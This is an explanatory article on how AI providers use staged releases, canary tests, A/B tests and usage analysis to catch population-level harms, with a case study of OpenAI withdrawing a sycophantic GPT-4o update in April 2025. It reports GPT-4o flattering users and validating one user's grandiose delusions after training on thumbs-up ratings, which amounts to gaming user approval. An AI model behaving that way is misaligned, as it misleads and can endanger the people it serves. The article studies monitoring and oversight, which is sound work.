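# Staged releases and aggregate usage analysis as ways to detect population-level effects of AI

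## How AI models are released and watched after launch

In a staged release, an AI provider gives a new model, or a new version of an existing one, to a small share of users first and then to the rest in steps, deciding at each step whether to continue. Providers are companies that develop models and make them available, usually from their own servers, so they can change a model for every user within a day or two. They also study how people use a model after launch. One form of this study, aggregate usage analysis, looks for patterns across many conversations or sessions without reporting on any one user.

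Engineers use staged releases and aggregate usage analysis mainly to catch ordinary faults. Both can also reveal population-level effects, which depend on how many copies of a model are in use or appear only when many uses are examined together. A laboratory test usually examines one copy answering one request. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in the spring of 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and some effects across that many people can't be detected in any single answer.

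### From internal use to full release

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how a new version reaches ChatGPT. Staff run the candidate through offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and general chat. Experienced employees also talk to it at length, which the company informally calls "vibe checks". Staff run safety evaluations too, and in 2025 the ones that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. If the candidate still looks good, OpenAI runs an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of randomly chosen users while others keep the old one.

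Staff also try out new versions in their own work, but they often do not run exactly what the public runs. In March 2026 Anthropic, the provider of the Claude models, shipped a change to Claude Code, its coding agent (an AI system that takes actions with tools over many steps, rather than only answering). The change should have cleared the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after an hour's pause. Because of a bug, it cleared the reasoning again on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the bug got past code review, automated tests and staff use. Two unrelated experiments, one of them running only inside the company, made it hard to reproduce, and finding the cause took more than a week.

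A canary release is the first small stage of a rollout, which engineers watch for faults before they widen it. It is named after the canaries that miners took underground to warn them of gas. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a handbook chapter for software engineers, gives the example of a new version that fails on 20 per cent of requests. Sending it only 5 per cent of the traffic cuts the overall failure rate from 20 per cent to 1 per cent. But a change that small hardly shows in a chart of total errors, so engineers have to plot the canary and the rest of the service (the control) separately and compare them. If the gap is too wide, the rollout should pause and go back, or a person should step in. How long engineers can watch depends on how often the company releases new versions. A team that releases daily cannot watch each canary for a week without running several at once, and Google strongly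 advises against running even two.

That method works better for a web service than for a chatbot. A web server usually returns an error code when it fails, but when a model gives bad advice in fluent prose, the server logs a success. Providers of AI models therefore have to rely on how people react, which is a slower and much noisier signal.

Wider stages and full release can follow quickly. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 began reaching users on a Thursday and had reached all of them by Friday. The last step, if needed, is rollback, which means putting the earlier version back into service. OpenAI's rollback took about 24 hours. The night before, the company gave the model new standing instructions as a stopgap. Rollback can take much longer when a model runs on several companies' clouds. Anthropic began deploying a fix for a fault in its Claude service on 4 September 2025 and finished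 on Amazon's platform two weeks later.

In 2019, OpenAI used an earlier kind of staged release for GPT-2, a text generator. It published increasingly large versions as downloadable files, from 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in February to 1.5 billion in November, and looked for misuse between releases. When it released the largest version, OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse but acknowledged that it could not be aware of all threats. Because people could download the files, OpenAI could not have recalled them after release.

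### What a provider can and cannot record

Some signals come directly from users, who press thumbs up or thumbs down, choose between two answers side by side, and come back more or less often. OpenAI compares such figures between the groups in its A/B tests. Ratings come only from users who choose to give them, though. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), quotes a practitioner who expects people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy.

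Conversation text contains far more information, but a provider may restrict its own engineers' access to it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how the company's privacy rules, which limit when engineers can read conversations that users have not reported, kept them from examining the faulty answers they needed to reproduce a bug.

Agents also leave a log of which files they opened, which commands they ran, and in what order. During the problems with Claude Code in spring 2026, Stella Laurenzo, a user, analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from researching first towards editing first. InfoQ (2026) notes that Anthropic's account does not verify every claim she made, though it closely matches the symptoms. Such a change is fairly easy to see across several thousand sessions, but hard to see in one.

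Developers' records of how people use their models have large gaps. Many people reach a model through another firm's product, and the developer does not know how they use it unless that firm monitors use and shares what it finds, which privacy commitments to business customers can forbid. Developers cannot be sure from logs what a person meant by a request, and they usually have to guess whether the person took the advice, because the logs end when the person closes the window. The logs also leave out people who never used the product but live or trade with those who did. When one company's agent deals with another's, each company's logs cover only its own side of the exchange.

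### Three kinds of effect

Some population-level effects come from a small rate multiplied by a large volume. On 5 August 2025 a fault began sending about 0.8 per cent of requests for one Claude model to servers configured for much longer inputs, which made those answers worse. A routine change on 29 August raised the share of misrouted requests, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour. Anthropic estimates that about 30 per cent of the Claude Code users active in that period had at least one message misrouted.

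Testing one copy of a model can catch a rare fault, because the fault appears in individual replies, but the tester needs to run enough trials on the same machines that serve the public. Anthropic's evaluations missed this fault, in part because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company later promised more sensitive tests that run continuously on its live systems. The problem was with those particular tests, and more testing of the same kind can fix it.

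On 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default "reasoning effort" in Claude Code, a setting for how long the model thinks, from high to medium. Its internal tests had shown slightly weaker results and much shorter waits on most tasks, a reasonable trade for a single session. Users could switch back, and Anthropic showed them several reminders, but most kept the default, so one product decision changed the work of most users at the same time. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April after complaints.

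With coding, the worst result of this is a month of poorer code, but advice is more worrying. Human advisers make different mistakes, many of which cancel out across a population, whereas ten thousand conversations with one model may all err in the same direction. Testing one copy can measure that bias if someone thought to look for it. The test can't show what happens when everyone receives the same biased advice, say in a market or an election, since each transcript may look acceptable. An A/B test comes closer, but it also struggles when one person's outcome depends on which version other people received, a problem statisticians call interference.

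The remaining kind is interaction-driven harm, which arises between copies, or between copies and others, rather than inside any single session. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) separates what emerges when one agent interacts with its tools and memory from what emerges when agents interact with one another. An agent that wrecks a user's files with its own tools falls in the first group, so it is not an example of interaction-driven harm. Testing one copy tends to miss harm between copies because the test includes no other copy for it to interact with.

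*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) reports an experiment in which 24 copies of a language model played a naming game. At each step, two randomly chosen copies each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both scores rose if the letters matched and fell if they didn't. Each copy remembered only its own last five encounters, and the instructions never mentioned a group. The populations nonetheless settled on a single letter, and some letters won far more often than others. Copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had shown no significant preference among the letters when tested with empty memories, so a tester who stopped there would have reported an unbiased model.

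The bias came from how copies responded to their own history. In a version with two letters, a copy that had just matched almost always kept its letter, and a copy that had just failed almost always switched. By the third encounter, these responses favored one letter. After one particular history, a copy chose M with probability 0.85, but after the mirror image of that history it chose Q with probability only 0.45. Small asymmetries like this, repeated over many encounters, moved the whole group toward one letter.

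Testing small groups before launch helps only partly. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, varied the size of the population and found that the outcome changed with it. For one pair of words, individual copies of Meta's Llama model preferred one, but groups of six or more settled on the other. The size beyond which the result became fully predictable ranged from two copies to around ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. With the pair "her" and "his", four models that looked nearly identical when tested individually diverged in groups, with two settling on each word.

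These experiments were word games that rewarded agreement, and all the copies in a population came from the same model. The results for large populations come from a statistical approximation that the researchers had checked against the real models. The experiments therefore don't show how much harm deployed agents do to one another. They do establish that testing one copy, or even twenty, can get the direction of a group's behaviour wrong. *Emergence World* (2026) concludes that safety certification should test models inside representative mixtures of agents. Providers would find this difficult because the mixture includes other companies' agents and nobody knows the proportions before launch.

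### NIST's map of the gaps

The report by Rao and colleagues, which NIST published in March 2026 as AI 800-4, lists problems rather than giving instructions. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three online workshops in April and May 2025. One had 33 people from federal agencies, another had 26 outside experts, and the largest had 157 attendees. These add up to 216, though the report also gives a total of over 250. Two reviewers sorted the attendees' statements by theme, and the team did the same with excerpts from 87 papers, none later than June 2025. Early on, the team also asked three language models to propose categories, which staff then revised. This method shows what practitioners find difficult, but not how often things go wrong.

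The six categories of monitoring that came out of it are these:

| Category | Question | One difficulty on the list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Few reliable reference answers to check against |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Logs lie scattered over many machines |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and of high quality? | Little research on how people and AI change each other |
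| Security | Is the system secure against attack and misuse? | Detecting deceptive behaviour |
| Compliance | Does the system follow the relevant rules? | Little tracking of breaches of terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | No settled measures of benefit to people |

The report's entry on large-scale impacts, the category closest to population-level effects, is short. It notes that measures of benefit are missing and points to incident logs. These logs record one event at a time, so it is unclear how they can capture harm that is "distributed across thousands of people and potentially unobservable at the individual level", a problem raised in a paper that Rao and colleagues quote. A shared default produces this kind of harm. The remaining difficulty is with open-weight models such as GPT-2, whose files anyone can download and run. No central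 party sees how people use these models, and one attendee called them "impossible to retract".

The report narrows the category further by covering only an AI system and the components that interact with it directly. It leaves out societal indicators, economic trends and the spread of AI models. A monitor working within those limits could look for properties of a model that might have wide effects, but would not measure the effects. The entry does not mention harm between copies. The closest passages, under other headings, are an attendee's question about using identifiers to track unexpected behaviour by agents and a remark that communication delays make it impossible to record the state of every agent in a large system at the same moment.

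## What a small first release can and cannot detect

If a provider gives a new model to 1 per cent of users and sees no trouble, how reassuring that is depends first on how many conversations those users had. Drug researchers use the rule of three for the same problem, when no patient in a trial has a given side effect. If an event does not happen in n independent trials, the 95 per cent upper limit on its rate is about 3/n. When each trial has probability p of the event, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np), which falls to 5 per cent when np is about 3. A rate above 3/n would therefore produce at least one event with a probability of 95 per cent or more. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends the rule for samples above 30.

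If a service has 100 million conversations a day, a 1 per cent stage covers a million of them. A day without a single bad event puts the upper limit on the rate at 3 in a million (3/n), which still allows 300 bad events a day at full release. The same guide tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm before interpreting a zero. Chatbot providers often rely on complaints, which are the equivalent of the spontaneous reports that drug regulators distrust. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the regulators' guidance prefers 3/n to rates calculated from spontaneous reports, even though 3/n can overstate how common a side effect is.

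### Harms that need two copies to meet

Some harms happen inside single sessions, as when an agent deletes a user's files. The number of these events grows in proportion to the share of users who have the new version, so a harm that would happen 1,000 times a day at full release would happen 10 times a day at a 1 per cent stage. At that rate, the expected number of events reaches three in about 7 hours. By the arithmetic behind the rule of three, there is then a 95 per cent chance that at least one has happened.

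The second harm occurs only when two copies of the new version interact. Two purchasing agents might push each other into a bad deal, or two neighbouring petrol stations might both let the same software set their prices. If people meet at random, the chance that both sides have the new version is f × f, or 1 in 10,000 at this stage. The provider can expect 0.1 events a day, so three expected events take 30 days. *Staggered Rollout Designs Enable Causal Inference Under Interference Without Network Knowledge* (Cortez, Eichhorn and Yu, 2022) gives the general form. If an experimenter assigns each person the new version independently with probability p, the chance that all k people in a set get it is pᵏ. A harm that needs three copies would produce 0.001 events a day at 1 per cent, and three expected events would take more than eight years.

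Cortez and colleagues also describe a typical schedule, in which a platform such as LinkedIn widens a test from 1 to 20 per cent over five days. The two harms look like this along the way:

| Share of users | One-copy harm, events a day | Time to three expected events | Two-copy harm, events a day | Time to three expected events |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 10 | 7 hours | 0.1 | 30 days |
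| 2% | 20 | 3.6 hours | 0.4 | 7.5 days |
| 5% | 50 | 1.4 hours | 2.5 | 29 hours |
| 10% | 100 | 43 minutes | 10 | 7 hours |
| 20% | 200 | 22 minutes | 40 | 1.8 hours |

With one day at each stage, the two-copy harm reaches a total of three expected events only at the end of the third day. That is still much sooner than if the release stayed at 1 per cent, and the early stages do little damage. But their results are easy to misread. A week with no events at 1 per cent suggests that a one-copy harm would cause at most about 43 events a day at full release, while a two-copy harm could still cause up to about 4,300. An engineer who saw three two-copy events in a month at 1 per cent and scaled up in proportion would forecast 300 a month at full release, when the real figure would be 30,000.

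Some harms start only when the share of users with the release passes a threshold. A booking website may serve a few thousand agents without difficulty and fail when ten thousand arrive. If the threshold is 20 per cent of users, a 1 per cent stage will not reveal the harm, even with a longer wait or a better detector. Engineers can sometimes measure the limit, for example by testing how much traffic the website can take. Where nobody knows the limit, as with the group sizes at which Flint and colleagues saw populations of copies of a model change their choice, a provider can only widen the release in small steps and be ready to reverse it.

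All of this assumes that users meet at random, but colleagues deal mostly with colleagues, and a firm usually buys an agent for a whole department. *Graph cluster randomization* (2013) analyzes how this affects an experiment on a social network. If each person is independently assigned the new version with probability p, the probability that a person and all their contacts get it is p raised to the number of people in that group. If the experimenter instead assigns whole clusters with probability p, and the person and all their contacts belong to one cluster, the probability is p.

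The same correction works for the two-copy harm. Let c be the fraction of encounters that take place inside groups whose members all get the new version together. The expected number of events a day is then 1,000 × (cf + (1 − c)f²). With c at one half and a 1 per cent stage, that gives about 5 events a day, and the time needed to expect three events falls from 30 days to 14 hours. With c at one tenth, it is a little under three days. A provider that releases to whole firms will therefore see this kind of harm far sooner than one that picks accounts at random. Random selection is better for most other statistical purposes but close to the worst choice here. A provider may not know c, though, because its logs often show only one side of an encounter.

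The calculation also assumes that the harm occurs only when both sides of an encounter use the new version. If one new copy on either side is enough, the share of affected encounters is 2f − f². The 1 per cent stage then produces about 20 events a day, more than the one-copy harm does.

The other assumption is that someone recognises the harm when it happens. If staff recognise one case in twenty, the 7 hours become 6 days and the 30 days become 600. Background noise delays detection even more. Suppose the 1 per cent group already files about 100 complaints a day that look just like the new harm, and that this number varies by about 10 from day to day. Ten extra complaints a day would take four days to stand out by two standard deviations, even if engineers know the background rate exactly. An extra 0.1 a day would take 40,000 days, or about 110 years.

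A provider can lower the threshold for an alarm, but it will then withdraw some good versions. In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) tested a canary process for ordinary prediction models that starts at 20 per cent of traffic and rolls back when the new model's measured accuracy falls a set margin below the old one's. They describe this rule as an operational screen, not a significance test, and note that repeated checks raise the number of false rollbacks. When retraining was cheap, removing the canary, and rollback with it, gave better net results on 11 of their 13 data streams. It is hard to say how far this result carries over to chatbots, because the models' predictions could later be checked as right or wrong, and people monitoring a chatbot often can't check its answers that way.

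### When the comparison group suffers too

An A/B test accounts for background noise by comparing two groups that face the same background conditions. But the comparison is reliable only if one person's treatment doesn't affect another person's outcome, a condition statisticians call the stable unit treatment value assumption.

A new version of a booking agent might send far more requests to a ticket website than the old one did. Even if only one user in ten has the new version, the extra requests could slow the website down for everybody. The share of bookings that succeed might then fall from 90 per cent before the test to 80 per cent during it, both for users with the new version and for users with the old one. Comparing the two groups would show no difference, so the update would look harmless even though it had made every user worse off.

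Suppose a person's outcome falls by a if their own agent is the new version, and by a further b × f because of other people's agents, where f is the share of people who have the new version. The A/B test measures a. The provider needs to know a + b, the difference between everyone having the new version and nobody having it, which Cortez and colleagues call the total treatment effect. If a is zero, the test measures zero whether 1, 20 or 50 per cent of people have the new version, however large b is.

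Interference can also distort an effect without hiding it. In *Detecting Interference in A/B Testing with Increasing Allocation*, Han, Li and colleagues (2022) describe a LinkedIn test in which the measured difference shrank as the company gave the new version to more participants. They think the likely cause is competition, because a feature that helps one advertiser does so partly at the expense of others, and the advantage fades as rivals get it too. On a social network the difference often grows instead, because people comment more when they see friends commenting. *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (2026) describes a related bias on Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. Users with the new version shared with people in the comparison group and influenced their behavior, which made the effect look smaller than it was.

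Han and colleagues turned the LinkedIn observation into a statistical test. They take participants whose own version stayed the same between two stages and test whether changes in their contacts' versions predict changes in their outcomes. They then shuffle the other participants' assignments many times and check how often the shuffled data show a link at least as strong. LinkedIn uses the method to screen all its marketplace experiments. But it works only if some people are more exposed to the new version than others. Everyone who uses the ticket website is equally exposed, so the method would not detect an effect there.

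The overall success rate is more informative in that case. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) studies learning algorithms that train on each other's data during a test, which can make the worse algorithm look better. It uses changes in overall performance, as the new version's share grows, to judge whether to trust the sign of the A/B result. On the ticket website, an engineer who watched only the gap between the canary and the control would miss the fall in overall success from 90 to 80 per cent. The provider would still have to rule out a busy weekend as the cause of that fall.

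A more thorough remedy is to randomise whole groups, so that people who affect one another get the same version. The Kuaishou experiment did this by dividing its network of users into clusters, and an AI provider could use regions or firms. This reduces statistical power, because people in one group resemble each other and each extra person adds less information. The standard formula multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a group and ρ measures how alike its members are. If ρ is 0.05, 100,000 users in 1,000 firms of 100 give about as much information as 16,800 independent users. In 50 regions of 2,000, they give less information than 1,000 independent users would. A provider that randomises 50 regions also can't start with a 1 per cent release, because that would be half a region.

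The effects of a release can also spread between groups. Cortez and colleagues point out that many networks can't be divided cleanly into groups, and the bias grows with the number of links between groups. Splitting by region does nothing to contain effects on a ticket website that serves every region.

Randomising time periods avoids that problem. The provider gives everybody the new version on some randomly chosen days or hours and the old version on the rest, so the website faces one version at a time. But then the release is no longer small, and four weeks of daily switching yield only 28 observations. Effects may also carry over from one period to the next. What a user typed and what the model answered at one step change how both behave later, which *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) calls a spillover over time. Habits that people form under the new version can therefore persist after the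 provider restores the old one.

Cortez and colleagues propose using the stages of the rollout. If no harm needs more than two copies, the expected total at share f is a curve of the form Af + Bf², and a few stages are enough to fit it. Suppose a model causes both of the harms in the table, and the provider counts them together and sees 110 events a day at 10 per cent and 240 at 20 per cent. Scaling the first figure proportionally gives 1,100 a day at full release, but the fitted curve gives the correct figure of 2,000. The provider does not need to know who deals with whom, though *Analysis of Two-Stage Rollout Designs with Clustering for Causal Inference* (2024) adds that this knowledge may improve the estimate if a company has it.

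With one day of counts at each stage, random variation gives that forecast of 2,000 an error of about 1,100 in either direction. Thirty days at each stage would cut the error to about 200. Cortez and colleagues tested their estimator on simulated data and note that its assumptions generally exclude thresholds. A curve fitted only to data from below a threshold would not predict the abrupt change there.

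### Forecasting rare answers from small samples

For harms inside single sessions, researchers have found ways to learn more from a small sample than the rule of three allows, since the rule uses only a yes or no for each trial. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) ask how often a given request would produce the bad answer if someone sent it many times, which they call its elicitation probability. A request that the model refuses nearly every time may still have a small probability of getting through, and the size of that probability is informative even when nothing bad happens in the test.

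To make the forecast, the researchers measure the elicitation probability p for each request in a test set and convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. They plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high. Extreme value theory suggests that these points should lie close to a straight line, so they fit a line and extend it. With 1,000 test requests, they use the growth in score between the top 1 per cent and the top 0.1 per cent to forecast the score at the top 0.001 per cent, roughly the worst request among 100,000.

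In the main tests, a language model wrote requests for instructions on making ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances, and the researchers measured how four Claude models would respond. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of the time when they forecast 90,000 requests from 900. Their method underestimated the worst case 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. An underestimate makes a model look safer than it is. But the average error of their forecasts was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold. Since most forecasts were within tenfold, some of the others must have been wrong by a factor of thousands.

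Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence containing the dangerous fact. This takes little compute but misses every other way of stating the fact. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled whole answers, and in 75 per cent of cases the forecasts correctly predicted when the worst request would succeed more than half the time. The researchers acknowledge that their simulated deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the test sets, while real ones handle billions of requests. They also drew test and deployment requests from the same source, whereas real users change what they ask. OpenAI has since tried to forecast misbehaviour in its GPT-5 models by simulating deployment.

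*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the risk of any harmful answer, not just one fixed sentence. It first shows how much a single try can miss. The researchers gave Meta's Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests with no tricks in the wording. The model's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6 per cent of the requests, but 74 per cent produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries each.

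Trying each request ten thousand times takes a lot of compute, so the researchers use importance sampling. They make an unsafe copy of the model by adding a direction to its internal activations that makes refusal less likely, and they collect answers from that copy. Then they weight each answer by how probable it is under the real model compared with the unsafe copy. If the copy gives a harmful answer 1,000 times more often, each occurrence counts as a thousandth. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000.

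With this method, the researchers also found that the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude when another model rephrased a request without trying to trick anyone. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the probability for Microsoft's Phi-4 went from about 1 in a million to 19 per cent. A provider therefore learns little from a single phrasing. Estimates over many phrasings did predict the worst case among requests that the researchers had held back. But the researchers split the 7,725 rephrased requests at random, so many of the held-back ones were probably rewordings of requests already in the sample, and real users' requests will vary more. The method needs access to the model's weights, which providers have and outside testers often lack. Another model judges which answers are harmful, and it can be wrong. The tests covered single answers from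 models that do not reason at length first.

Neither method models interaction between copies. Jones and colleagues calculate the chance of at least one bad answer among n requests as 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which treats each request as a separate draw with its own fixed probability. Angell and colleagues likewise treat unseen requests as independent draws from one distribution. In both, a larger deployment only adds draws. But when copies interact, one copy's answer becomes another's request, so the mix of requests changes as the share of users grows. Copies almost never meet at the 1 per cent stage, so a sample from that stage contains almost none of these interactions.

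Angell and colleagues sketch an extension to longer conversations, with a simulated user who replies to each answer. A tester could replace the simulated user with a second copy of the model and estimate how often a conversation between two copies goes wrong. To estimate the number of such events per day, the provider would still need to know how often copies interact and in what groups.

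## The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025

A chatbot is sycophantic when it tells users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their own good. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model, for all ChatGPT users. The new version flattered people so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. The fault appeared in single answers and didn't depend on more than one copy of the model, so a small first release had a good chance of catching it. OpenAI ran an A/B test before the launch, but the result helped persuade the company to go ahead.

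OpenAI published two explanations, a brief one on 29 April and a longer one on 2 May. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) later added details in the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Some of these details do not fit easily with the company's account.

### How the training tipped towards flattery

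To make an update, OpenAI fine-tunes a base model on examples of good answers and then applies reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover matters such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and staff decide how much each one counts.

For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also gave the model fresher data and changed how it used memory (what ChatGPT retains from a user's earlier conversations). Each change had looked beneficial when tested individually. OpenAI initially assessed that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

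Changes that each look harmless can together make a model flatter users, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the old training favoured a frank answer over a flattering one by 0.2 points, and each of three changes moved the balance 0.08 points towards flattery. Any one change alone leaves the frank answer 0.12 points ahead, so a test of that change finds nothing wrong. All three together put the flattering answer 0.04 points ahead, and training then pushes the model towards it. OpenAI did not disclose the real weights or each change's share of the effect. The employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries said the company had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

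### Why four kinds of check did not stop it

The offline evaluations, including behavioural ones, generally looked good, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on launches measured sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but that work was not yet part of the launch process. Testing for sycophancy was feasible, since Anthropic had developed a test in 2022.

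The safety evaluations that could block a launch were unlikely to catch the update's sycophancy, such as telling a sincere user that a poor business plan is brilliant, because they mostly tested for malicious use. OpenAI also tested answers on subjects such as suicide and health, and it measured hallucination and deception, but mainly to track progress.

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers built many candidates, kept the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores, and A/B tested those on users. Users preferred the answers of the new version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

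Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing, and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. But a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users. Three employees said the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The two accounts can both be true if the discussion never became a formal objection, but the newspaper's version suggests the fault was much better known inside the company. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called that the wrong decision.

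### Why more A/B data would not have helped

Suppose users compare two answers side by side and choose the new version's answer 52 per cent of the time, entirely because it flatters them. After 10,000 comparisons the standard error is half a percentage point, so the result is four standard errors above an even split. After a million comparisons it is forty standard errors above. The larger test makes the company more certain of a result it is misreading, because more data reduces random error but not bias in the measure.

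How OpenAI trained and selected the update made this bias worse. OpenAI had just trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it judged A/B tests partly by the same kind of rating. It then chose the one of several candidates that users reacted to best. Both training and selection favour the version that is best at winning approval, whatever the reason for it.

A longer test might not have helped either. OpenAI said in its first account that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully allowed for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. But one of its measures was whether people returned daily, and growing dependence would count as success on that measure. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study of 981 people that OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in autumn 2024, in which the heaviest users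 of ChatGPT had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Unhappy people may use it more, so the study does not prove that heavy use did the damage, but it does make daily return a doubtful sign that a product is good for someone.

A small test that measured flattery directly could have caught the fault. Suppose reviewers had read 500 random answers from each version and found gross flattery in 10 per cent of the old version's answers and 20 per cent of the new one's. That gap would be more than four standard errors.

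Sample size matters more for the rarer harms that may follow from flattery. In a sample of conversations after August 2025, OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 per cent of users, equivalent to about 560,000 people. A test group of 10,000 would contain about seven such users. If an update doubled that to fourteen, the difference could easily be due to chance. With 100,000 users in each group, the numbers would be 70 and 140, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. But in spring 2025 OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material.

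### What staff saw and what the public saw

The events ran as follows:

| Date (2025) | Inside OpenAI | In public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thursday 24 April | Rollout begins | |
| Friday 25 April | Rollout reaches all of ChatGPT's roughly 500 million weekly users | Chief executive Sam Altman agrees with a complaint that the model is "yes-man like" |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | Staff monitor usage and feedback, and by Sunday conclude that the model is not behaving as intended | Complaints spread, and on Sunday Altman calls the model "too sycophant-y and annoying" |
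| Late on Sunday 27 April | Staff change the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation | |
| Monday 28 April | Full rollback begins and takes about 24 hours | |
| Tuesday 29 April | Earlier version back in service | OpenAI publishes its first account |

Altman replied on the Friday, according to The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here's why* (2025), two days before OpenAI says the problem became clear. The company said it had watched "early usage and internal signals, including user feedback", but did not say which signal was decisive. It is therefore unclear whether any internal measure revealed the problem before the public pointed it out. If users were still rating the answers highly, as they had in the A/B test, the internal data may even have favored keeping the update.

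The complaints were easy to check because people posted the model's answers. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) describes a user who claimed to have sacrificed three cows and two cats to save a toaster. The model appeared to reassure them. In a more worrying example reported by the Ukrainian news site Babel, a user wrote of feeling like a "god" and a "prophet", and the model called this incredibly powerful.

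Posts like these prove that the behaviour existed but don't show how common it was. They come from people who recognised the flattery and disliked it. People who believed it had less reason to complain and may have been in more danger. OpenAI published no figure for how often the withdrawn version flattered people or how many it harmed. It also did not say how many users took part in the A/B test, how long the test ran, or how much they preferred the new version.

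Changing the system prompt was quick, but its effect was limited. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive quoted in The Decoder (2025), pointed out that sycophancy learned in fine-tuning is stored in the model's weights, so instructions cannot simply turn it off. OpenAI later wrote that system prompts affect answers less than further training does.

The rollback did not entirely remove the problem. OpenAI returned to a version from late March, called GG internally, and described its responses as more balanced. But Altman had complained on the Sunday about "the last couple of" updates, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among the sycophantic versions. They report that OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. An A/B test compares a candidate only with the version before it, so if several successive updates each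 make the model slightly more flattering, each test measures only a small part of the total increase.

OpenAI had seen signs of a wider problem earlier. In March, Altman and other leaders received emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it.

In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues at Berkeley (2026) asked whether an outsider could have seen the change sooner. They analysed 137,154 posts from the largest ChatGPT forum on Reddit. Software sorted the posts into topics, and a statistical test checked each day whether a topic had grown by more than 5 per cent over its earlier level. The test keeps the chance of any false alarm to 10 per cent, even with continuous checking. For posts about using ChatGPT as a therapist, it would have raised an alert as early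 as 29 October 2024, six months before the withdrawn update.

The researchers chose the therapy topic by hand, already knowing that it had become important. When they used the topics that the software had learned from the forum's first 16 weeks, the test never raised an alert. Reddit users are also more likely than the general public to be young, educated and male. Most importantly, an alert would have shown that more people were writing about ChatGPT as a therapist, but not that the model had begun to flatter them. It might still have changed what OpenAI tested, since the company said in May 2025 that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus.

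### The promised changes and what came of them

In its two accounts OpenAI promised, among other things, to:

- treat problems of behaviour, including personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement and the A/B results look good;
- add sycophancy evaluations to the launch process, and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests;
- give long-term satisfaction more weight than short-term feedback;
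- in some cases, let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase before launch;
- announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations;
- let users choose among several personalities.

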